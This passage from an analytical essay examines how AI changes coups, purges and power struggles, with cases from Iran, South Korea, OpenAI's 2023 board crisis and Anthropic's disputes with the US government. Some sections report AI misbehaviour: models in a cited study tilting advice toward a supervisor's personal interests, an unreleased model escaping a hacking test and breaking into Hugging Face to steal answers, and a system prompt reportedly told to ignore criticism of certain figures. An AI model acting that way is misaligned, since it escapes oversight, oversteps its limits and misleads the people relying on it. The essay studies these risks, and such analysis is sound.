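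Once a regime has identified its opponents, somebody has to arrest them. Lian (2026) observes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that rulers still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran is the clearest recent case. The government had installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that these did not prevent the January 2026 protests, the largest since 1979. The regime survived because its forces, including foreign Shia militias, fired live ammunition at the protesters, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. The case shows how much the regime depended on armed men who were willing to shoot, but not whether autonomous weapons could have replaced them, since the regime did not try.

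### The engineers

A ruler who replaces subordinates with AI no longer has to watch them. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news and held up a sign against the invasion of Ukraine. Computer-generated anchors can't protest on air as she did, and two years later Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state network RT, told an interviewer that RT had a growing number of them.

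But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler will rarely understand their work well enough to check it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne. Engineers who run a surveillance system decide which information reaches the ruler and in what form. If they made a deal with a challenger, they could hold back an alert for a few hours or let camera feeds fail when it would help him, and the ruler might not find out until the challenger had arrived.

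For engineers with access to the ruler's AI, that access matters more than having a more capable AI of their own, because they can use his AI against him or keep its warnings from him.

Local officials in China have already used a control system for their own ends, though not against the national leadership. To control disease during the pandemic, the authorities introduced a colour-coded health app that determined who could travel, so whoever could change the codes could also use them to stop a protest. In 2022, depositors in Henan province wanted to protest after a corruption scandal at rural banks. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling.

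Automation leaves the ruler with fewer potential traitors, but each could do more damage. Suppose each person the ruler depends on has an independent 2% chance of being willing to betray him in a given year. Among 2,000 soldiers, someone will almost certainly be willing, but one disloyal soldier can do little. If 20 engineers replace them, the chance that anyone is willing falls to 33%, but a single disloyal engineer might be able to disable the whole state's surveillance.

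The ruler can reduce the risk by dividing the engineers into two teams of ten and requiring both to approve any change. The chance that both teams contain a willing traitor is about 3%, and the traitors would still have to find each other. This is counterbalancing again, with some of the usual drawbacks. Teams meant to distrust each other will be slow to repair a failing system, and either can withhold approval when the ruler needs it.

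Most autocracies could not build the best AI at home. They would have to rent it from foreign companies, which can cut off access.

### Whether AI takes sides

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) provides some evidence against the premise that AI has no faction. It tested eight frontier models from different laboratories as assistants reporting to a supervisor. Without being told to, the models shifted their recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests, even when this harmed the organisation. The effect was stronger when they reported to the chief executive than when they reported to the board or an outside auditor. In their reasoning, the models typically adopted the supervisor's point of view, did the calculations and then dismissed the objections.

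If models behave the same way in government, an AI that reports to the interior minister may favour him, while an identical copy in the defence ministry may favour his rival. The ministers' factions would then survive even if AI replaced everyone beneath them. A ruler could try to prevent this by making every copy loyal to him alone. The tests were set in companies and measured only the advice that models gave, so they don't show that a model would help its supervisor in a coup.

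AI can also exceed its instructions when no rival has tampered with it. Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe how, in July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to steal the answers. OpenAI had switched off the model's safety filters for the test. The model was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set, which is very different from wanting to rule a country. But a ruler whose machines behaved like this could not count on them to stay within his orders.

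*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that an authoritarian state can't threaten AI or appeal to its honour, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in any human sense. This matters less if the state can retrain a disobedient system or switch it off. But a ruler who relies on retraining has to notice the disobedience first, and needs somebody who can retrain the system.

### AI that maintains itself

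One objection to Gunitsky and Schneier is that AI may soon do the engineers' work as well. A prominent AI researcher Gunitsky spoke to expects AI systems to become fully autonomous soon, though Gunitsky doubts that this will happen in the foreseeable future. If the researcher is right, the ruler's dependence on engineers is temporary and endangers him only until it ends.

A large system that ran for a year or more without human maintenance would support the researcher's view better than AI that writes most of a developer's code, which would not be enough to prove it. The system would have to recover from failures nobody had rehearsed, including deliberate attempts to corrupt it. It would also need electricity, spare parts, and people or machines to replace broken hardware. The ruler would need a way to confirm that the system still obeyed him without asking an expert. This last condition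 seems the hardest to meet, because if he used a second AI to inspect the first, he would have to trust the second.

How rulers treat their engineers would also be informative. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia gave technology workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages, and it exempted many of them when it mobilised reservists that September. If autocrats stopped courting engineers while relying more on AI, this would be good evidence that they no longer needed them. The United Arab Emirates may provide an early test of how many people are still needed to keep AI agents running, since its prime minister announced in 2026 that agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

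### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's martial law crisis is a useful test because its outcome depended heavily on the people who carried out the president's orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup by declaring martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so much depended on whether 151 of them could meet.

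Yoon's defence minister and head of military counterintelligence were loyal to him, and both had gone to his old high school. Lower down, officers and soldiers delayed or refused to carry out parts of his plan. An officer in the Capital Defense Command delayed flight clearance for the special forces' helicopters by about forty minutes. The soldiers broke windows to enter the Assembly, but most of them avoided hurting the staff and citizens who stood in their way. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to drag people out of the chamber, and that he had not done so. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. A colonel testified that he had told follow-up troops to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the building.

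Police closed the gates, so some members climbed the fence. At about one in the morning all 190 members who had got in, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and about three and a half hours after the vote Yoon announced he would comply. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. It found that the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

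No armed service fought for the Assembly, so Yoon did not need a stronger force than a rival's. He needed people who would do as they were told. Automation would have affected each obstacle differently:

| Obstacle in December 2024 | Would automation remove it? |
|---|---|
| Delayed helicopter clearance | Yes, if the system that controls the airspace obeys the president |
| Soldiers' reluctance to use force | Yes, if machines replace the soldiers and have no limits of their own |
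| Commanders who did not carry out orders | Only if the president can command the machines without them |
| Citizens and staff in the way | Partly, since machines could clear them by open violence |
| The Assembly's vote | No, but machines could keep members out of the building |
| The Constitutional Court's ruling | No, but the ruling depends on somebody to enforce it |

Automation would have been most useful for removing the obstacles the president faced in the first three hours. If the Assembly had had equally good AI, it could have warned members sooner and helped them find a way in, but it could not have moved the machines blocking the door. At this stage of a self-coup, a president who really controls the machines needs them only to be capable enough to keep members out, even if the Assembly's AI is just as good.

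Programming the machines to obey the law might have prevented this, but they would also have needed a rule for whom to obey while Yoon delayed. The constitution required him to lift martial law after the vote, and he took more than three hours to say that he would. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer 2025) describes similar legal confusion in the United States when a senior commander refuses an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. A soldier in that position can go slowly and wait for the courts, but a machine would do so only if someone had anticipated the situation and programmed it to.

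The attempt was also hurried, and many soldiers did not know where they were going until they arrived, so conscience was probably not the only reason they hesitated. A president with a better plan might have got further with the same troops. Even with machines, a president could have met resistance, because an engineer who objected could have grounded the helicopters as effectively as the officer at the Capital Defense Command delayed them.

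### Where the rivalry goes

Automation can remove rivals whose power lies in their numbers, such as soldiers who won't shoot and officials who won't cooperate. The remaining rivalry shifts to the people who can change or command the AI systems. There are far fewer of them, so a ruler may find it easier to pay them well, watch them and keep them apart. But each can do much more damage, and they are the people best placed to mislead the AI that watches them.

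Whether the ruler needs better AI than these insiders depends on what they do. If an engineer leaves, the ruler needs AI that can do the engineer's job. If the engineer stays and tampers with the system, the ruler needs tools good enough to detect whatever tampering the engineer can hide. In that case relative capability matters again, but between a few insiders and whoever checks their work.

A ruler would have no insiders to fear only if his AI maintained itself and he could verify without help that it obeyed him alone. Nobody has shown that this is possible. Even such a ruler would grow old or fall ill, as Hafez al-Asad did in 1983, and would have to decide who should receive the command codes after him. Anyone who hoped to be chosen, or feared that someone else would be, would have a reason to try to get the codes early.

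## Contests inside AI companies and between companies and governments

The engineers who run a ruler's AI may depend on the company that developed it, and that company can have factions of its own. A developer insider is an executive, employee or supervising official with privileged access to a developer's models, weights or computing power. Such a person may control any of four things:

- use of the best model
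- its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that someone would need to copy it
- the computing power to run it
- the right to grant other people access or take it away

Usually several people or organisations hold these between them.

### Four kinds of control

A developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe three ways a developer might share it internally: with the whole company, with selected teams, or with a few leaders, in the extreme case the chief executive alone. They had little evidence about which option developers choose, because the companies publish little about it.

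An employee of an AI company may be able to use a model in ways that no customer can. Developers experiment with versions that refuse no request, and an employee who can write the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each request, could tell the model to serve his own interests. Stix and colleagues mention a report that xAI's Grok 3 model once had instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm the report. But an employee who can only use the model loses access as soon as the company closes his account.

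The company can't cut off someone who has copied its model's weights, but the thief needs hardware to run them. If the company runs a million copies of the model and the thief has one hundredth of its computing power, he can run only 10,000 copies, though each is just as capable. That may be plenty for searching personnel records, but in a contest where numbers matter, the company has a hundred times as many copies. The thief's model also goes out of date, because he has neither the staff nor the chips to train a successor.

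The company that owns the hardware an AI model runs on may have no say over who uses the model. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), Anthropic has put its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 on the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. Amazon supplies the machines, but Anthropic decides which public-sector security teams qualify. Amazon could presumably switch the machines off, but that would cut off everyone using the model there.

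The right to grant access to a model may belong to people who couldn't run it themselves, such as a company's directors or a government department. That right is effective only while the people who run the model comply.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave customers access to the model but not to all of its capabilities. *Path to Astra* names it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. Testers therefore have a capability edge over customers even though both have the best model, and whoever at OpenAI can lift the restriction decides who gets that edge.

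### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are close to four months, though AISI's uses an 80% success rate.

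If the horizon doubles every D months, a developer that is L months ahead can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Lead | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months, METR's estimate for 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead has AI that can complete tasks twice as long as a rival's AI can. When the rival's AI succeeds at half of eight-hour tasks, the leader's succeeds at half of sixteen-hour tasks. A thief who copied the developer's weights but couldn't improve them would, after a year, have AI that handles tasks one eighth as long as the developer's.

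Nobody knows how to convert task length into strength in a coup. Suppose, generously, that AI with twice the horizon made each soldier twice as effective. The 2,000 plotters facing 10,000 troops need AI five times as effective for even odds, so they would need a lead of a little over nine months. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the real figure could be very different.

AISI's cyber tests show how briefly one developer may be alone above a capability threshold. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and in May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it too. Both models faced the same test, so each only had to be good enough to finish it, and Anthropic's publicly known lead lasted about a month. Faster progress would not have lengthened that lead, because a developer that stays one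 month ahead crosses every threshold one month early. However, its AI can do more during that month when progress is fast.

Insiders may have a longer lead over the public than over their competitors. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a six-month lead amounts to nearly a threefold difference in task length. A government agency that uses only released models would be the full six months behind, while a competing developer with its own unreleased model might be only a few weeks behind.

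Developers can shorten the gap by giving defenders early access. unwire.hk reports that some organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how large the gap is. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind two US encryption standards, with findings from an internal Claude research model. Hours earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing on whether advanced AI could break encryption. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the papers' new method fell far short of breaking either standard. This was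 reassuring, but the panel was assessing published work, and an insider who meant to misuse such a method would not have published it for outsiders to assess.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how far insiders can stay ahead of everyone else. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025 it estimated that the average gap was about three months. A September 2026 comparison suggests that a gap remains. On an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best closed model scored 58, while Xiaomi said its new open model scored 46.3. The difference in points does not measure the lag in months. Developers may also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

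A faction can run an open model without a developer's permission, and no developer can cut off its access, but the faction needs its own machines to run the model.

### Whether faster progress makes a short lead decisive

A lead of a few months sounds too short to matter much. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that it could be enough for world dominance if progress were fast:

1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten everyone in 1910.
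2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, thirty years' worth of progress will take between three years and about four months.
3. One project could keep a lead that long, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and investors will support a company through years of losses.
4. One project might therefore become able to take over the world, even without a sudden breakthrough.

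Kokotajlo put the chance of this at 30% or more if progress sped up that much. On spying, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

He later realized he had made a serious mistake in the argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and the rest of the world discovers 100 a year, the project is a year ahead. If the rest of the world speeds up tenfold, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks. A three-year lead in the fast world therefore takes 3,000 ideas, as many as a thirty-year lead in the slow one, so the lead needed for dominance is shorter in time but no easier to get.

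If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay ahead by the same amount of time while everyone accelerated, as the leading economy does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model. But if the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, its rivals get those ideas too, and its lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that one project is less likely to dominate the more widely progress is spread. He still thought a single company might dominate if it did about 30% of the important research when the acceleration began.

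Critics also objected that a company that hoards its technology earns less than one that sells it, and so has less to spend on research. This objection is weaker for AI companies, which can sell the use of a model without giving away the weights or the research behind it. A stronger objection is that a project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for roughly one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so a comparison between great powers has little bearing on it. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny force. But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, which makes him a better example of someone exploiting his rivals' divisions than of technology winning by itself.

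A faction might need a smaller lead in AI capability to seize one country than to defeat the whole world. But its main opponent is its own government, which can read the same public research, buy the second-best model and, unlike foreign competitors, send police to the data centre.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. As the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, it had the legal right to dismiss him, but within five days it agreed to take him back.

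Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest on the day the board dismissed Altman. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, said it would hire both men to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Only one of those four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat in the settlement.

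The directors had the right to choose who ran the company and therefore who controlled its models, but Microsoft owned the computing power and had a licence to much of OpenAI's existing technology. The directors also lacked the cooperation of the people who knew how to build the next model. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept the weights of GPT-4 but would have had hardly anyone to improve them.

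The board may not have known much about the models either. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The quality of anyone's AI had almost no effect on the outcome. Both sides worked for the same company, and GPT-4 could neither replace the staff nor win them over. The staff's decision was more like the coordination game that Singh describes among army officers. An employee who resigned alone would lose his job and change nothing, but 700 resigning together would destroy the company. Employees could see from the letter how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer reduced what they would lose by leaving.

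The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. As with the Ghanaian officers, their loyalty is hard to separate from self-interest. The board lost despite having the clearer legal authority. A law firm that reviewed the affair found in 2024 that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

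Better AI might change the result of a similar dispute. Stix and colleagues argue that developers have a very strong incentive to automate their own researchers. They quote John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, whose median estimate for when his job would be fully automated was 2029. If a model could do most of the research, a mass resignation would be a much weaker threat, because whoever controlled the weights and computing power could let the staff leave.

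### Anthropic and the Defense Department, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, following the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

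The department had relied on Claude a good deal. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* repeats a report that American forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC for the claim that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Claude was evidently good enough to be useful to the military, but this did not protect Anthropic.

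One reason may be that other developers had models almost as good. If Claude is worth 100 to the department and the next best model is worth 90, the department loses 10 by switching. A developer's bargaining power over a customer therefore depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, and a lead of about a month gives it little power.

The court case also depended on who controlled a model that the customer already had. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government customers, after deployment. The appeals court in Washington still ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to passages quoted in ETV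 Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the company probably had noble intentions but held that its motives did not matter.

Even a customer with a working copy of a model may be unable to make it do something that its developer trained it to refuse. Developer insiders could use such training to hinder a president's self-coup, but also to hinder a lawful military operation. The judges worried about interference with lawful operations.

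Anthropic had more success against the designation that the department made under a separate law. In August a federal judge in California struck it down, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that Hegseth had announced the surviving designation first and supplied the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its challenge to that designation, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing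 is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The restrictions don't fully explain why the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI says its own contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its terms may differ from Anthropic's in important ways. OpenAI also says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, which is easier for a government to accept. The California ruling suggests that the department wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public.

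So far neither side has got what it wanted. The department can't use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic could probably afford to refuse because it had many other customers. In November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, which Adevărul reports is the most any company has raised that way.

The government also doesn't behave as one customer. The September ruling doesn't keep Anthropic out of the rest of the federal government. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who defends the exclusion, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May because it was so good at finding software flaws. Public-sector security teams can now apply to use its successor.

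### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them the company's employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

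CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too. If Anthropic understood the government correctly, officials were worried about what the model could do, and Anthropic answered that it could do no more than its competitors' models. That comparison is a good reason not to single out one company, but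 it would not reassure a government that thought all such models too dangerous to release.

During those eighteen days, Anthropic still had the weights, and the order did not take away its computing power. The government had neither, but it still decided who could use the models. The order also divided the company's staff, since an American researcher could lawfully keep using a model that a foreign colleague could not. A government that wanted to weaken a faction of insiders could deliberately divide staff in the same way.

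### Insiders as a faction

The table compares what mattered in each conflict. The entries are judgements, especially for the Defense Department dispute, which is still in court.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Defense Department | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model quality | No effect on who won | Made Claude useful but did not prevent its exclusion | Probably prompted the order |
| Staff | Decisive | No clear role | Foreign employees lost access |
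| Money | Made the threat to leave credible | Probably helped Anthropic refuse | Little effect |
| Law | Favoured the losing side | One ruling for each side | Basis of the order |
| State coercion | None | Ended most military use | Decisive |

Having better AI than the other side did not settle any of these conflicts. In the two disputes with the government, only Anthropic had the models. In the third conflict, both sides belonged to the company that had the model.

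The cases also suggest that insiders are rarely a single faction. OpenAI's directors, executives and employees wanted different things, and Sutskever changed sides within days. The staff fully became a faction when almost all of them publicly committed to acting together. They had power for the same reason a ruler's soldiers and officials do, because they could refuse to work.

None of the three conflicts was a coup. OpenAI's staff and directors fought over a company, and neither side used force or tried to take over a government. Anthropic turned down a contract term and went to court. The government's conduct is harder to judge because a judge found part of it unconstitutional, but unlawfully punishing a company is much less than seizing the powers of the courts or Congress. Anthropic could still sue, and it won one of its cases.

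The insiders also had no armed force and made no attempt to get any. When the June order arrived, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding but complied. To defy such an order, a company would have had to keep its staff at work and its data centres supplied with electricity while the government prosecuted its executives. Having the best model would not have helped much with either.

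## Why an expected shift in AI strength can provoke a coup or a purge

An army faction that expected to lose its AI as suddenly as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 could use force while it still had the strength. Whether the faction would gain from this depends on how much weaker it expects to become and whether the ruler can credibly promise not to exploit the change.

### Striking while it can still win

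The commitment problem that gives De Bruin's counterweights a reason to fight can also lead a group that is about to fall behind to attack first. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell (not the coup researcher Jonathan Powell) asks why two sides fight when fighting destroys part of what they want, so that some peaceful division would leave both better off. One reason is that they misjudge each other's strength. He argues that they may also fight when they judge it correctly, because nothing will hold the stronger side to the bargain later.

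In a hypothetical example, control of the government is worth 100 and fighting over it destroys a fifth of that value, leaving 80 for the winner. A faction has a 50% chance of beating the ruler today but only a 20% chance next year, so fighting is worth 40 to the faction today and 16 next year.

The ruler also expects 40 from a fight today, so both sides should prefer an even split worth 50 each. But next year the ruler can offer the faction 16 and dare it to fight for more. Because the faction foresees this, it strikes today unless it receives at least 24 now, in a form that the ruler can't take back. A cabinet post doesn't count, because the ruler can dismiss the minister, while money in a foreign bank does. (The 24 must come from outside the prize. If the ruler paid it out of the prize, there would be less to fight over next year, and the faction would need about 28.6.)

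The figure of 24 assumes that the ruler will drive the hardest possible bargain. Powell's general condition allows for a kinder ruler. Next year the ruler could get 64 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise that left him with less than that. The most he can credibly promise the faction is therefore 36, which is still 4 less than it can get by striking today. If fighting destroys a share d of the prize, and the faction's chance of winning will fall by Δ, a faction that cares about the future almost as much as the present strikes when

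Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side of the inequality is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two opponents save by not fighting. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.20.

| Share of the prize that fighting destroys | Smallest fall in the faction's chance that makes it strike |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 30% | 42.9 points |

A faction with even odds of winning can't lose more than 50 percentage points, so an expected loss never gives it a reason to strike if fighting would destroy more than a third of the prize. Most coups are bloodless and presumably destroy much less, so a fairly modest expected loss might provoke one. This may also help explain De Bruin's finding that new security forces provoke coup attempts, since an army might act early if it expects the new force to be stronger next year.

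The speed of the faction's decline matters because it limits how much the ruler can hand over in time. In the example, even his most generous credible promise leaves the faction 4 short. A ruler who can hand over 1 a month will make up the difference if the decline takes eight months, but if it happens overnight, he has to hand over all 4 at once.

An advantage to moving first can have the same effect without any long-term trend. A side that holds back lets its rival strike first, which, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. Suppose two equal sides each win more often when they attack than when they are attacked. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, peace breaks down once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 62.5%, and if it destroys 5%, the threshold falls to 52.6%.

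Powell wrote about wars between states. He names a coup as one way for a group to lock in its share and draws on other people's models of coups, but the domestic factions in his own model start a foreign war to stay in power. Applying his condition to coups therefore requires a small inference.

### Purges when rivals are weak

Whichever side expects to grow weaker relative to the other has a reason to act first, rivals by staging a coup and a ruler by purging them. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who uses his office to gain power at the expense of the allies he governs with, who may threaten a coup to stop him. The model produces "contested" dictatorships, in which the allies can still threaten him credibly, and "established" ones, in which he has become too strong for that. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach,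 Sonin and Svolik 2016) attributes his success to his allies' imperfect view of his actions and to the fact that nobody can make binding commitments.

Purges fit the first condition badly, because rulers often carry them out in public. Saddam Hussein typically announced the names of officers he suspected, and Kim Jong Un dismissed his uncle in front of a party meeting. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses such cases to ask how a ruler can purge rivals who see the purge coming. Some purges fail. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers refused to follow the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif.

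Sudduth's answer is that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. The model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how hard to purge, and his rivals either attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability p₁, or wait. If they wait, their chance in the second period is p₂/(1 + c), where c measures the severity of the purge. They tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves their chance no lower than it is now, so the harshest purge that they will accept is

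c = p₂/p₁ − 1

If the rivals have a 20% chance now and would recover to 50%, c can be as high as 1.5, because 50% divided by 2.5 is 20%. The ruler takes away their whole recovery without giving them a reason to resist today. If their chance is 50% now and 20% later, as in the earlier illustration, they attempt a coup at once, even if he purges nobody. The model doesn't let him buy them off in the first period, though Sudduth acknowledges that allowing this would be a useful extension.

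To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and found them in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. Sudduth treated a successful coup as a sign that the new ruler's rivals were temporarily weak, because everyone had just seen how many officers supported the ruler. Leaders who took power in a coup were less likely than others to be overthrown in another during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge during roughly their first six. Leaders who took power by other means faced the greatest danger of a coup at the start of their rule, when they also purged least.

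Sudduth also found more purges, and purges of higher-ranking officers, when the estimated risk of a successful coup fell below the country's usual level. The estimate depends partly on how long the leader has ruled and how he came to power, which the first test also used, so this result adds less evidence than an independent test would. A low risk might also mean that officers were content rather than weak.

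One of Sudduth's examples fits the theory only in part. Jaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three officers who had helped him. Sudduth dates the dismissals to a few months after the coup, but they happened in November 1970. One of the three, Major Hashem al-Atta, overthrew Nimeiry in July 1971 and held the capital for about three days before loyal troops restored Nimeiry. The theory correctly predicts that al-Atta's coup would fail, but it also predicts that weak rivals would wait.

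*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) reports that dictators are more likely to purge "first-generation" elites, who have more power and better connections than later elites. This needn't contradict Sudduth, since a ruler may wait until his rivals as a group are weak and then remove the most dangerous of them. Recent cases are hard to classify. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) discusses China's announcement in January 2026 that its highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, was under investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether Xi Jinping acted because his generals were weak, because he feared them, or because Zhang had broken the rules, as the ministry said.

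### Sudan, 2013–2023

Sudan's war began during a dispute over when the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), one of the country's two main armed forces, would lose its independence. President Omar al-Bashir's government formed the RSF in 2013 from militias that had fought for it in Darfur. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, had his own chain of command, and Bashir used the force as a counterweight to the army. But in April 2019, after months of protests, Hemedti joined the generals who removed Bashir. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan became head of the ruling council, with Hemedti as his deputy, and that August they agreed to share power with civilians.

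On 25 October 2021 the two men took full control and detained the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. A civilian had been due to replace Burhan as head of the council within months, so the coup looks like an attempt to pre-empt an agreed loss of power. But the generals also wanted to protect the army's businesses and avoid prosecution for the killing of protesters in 2019.

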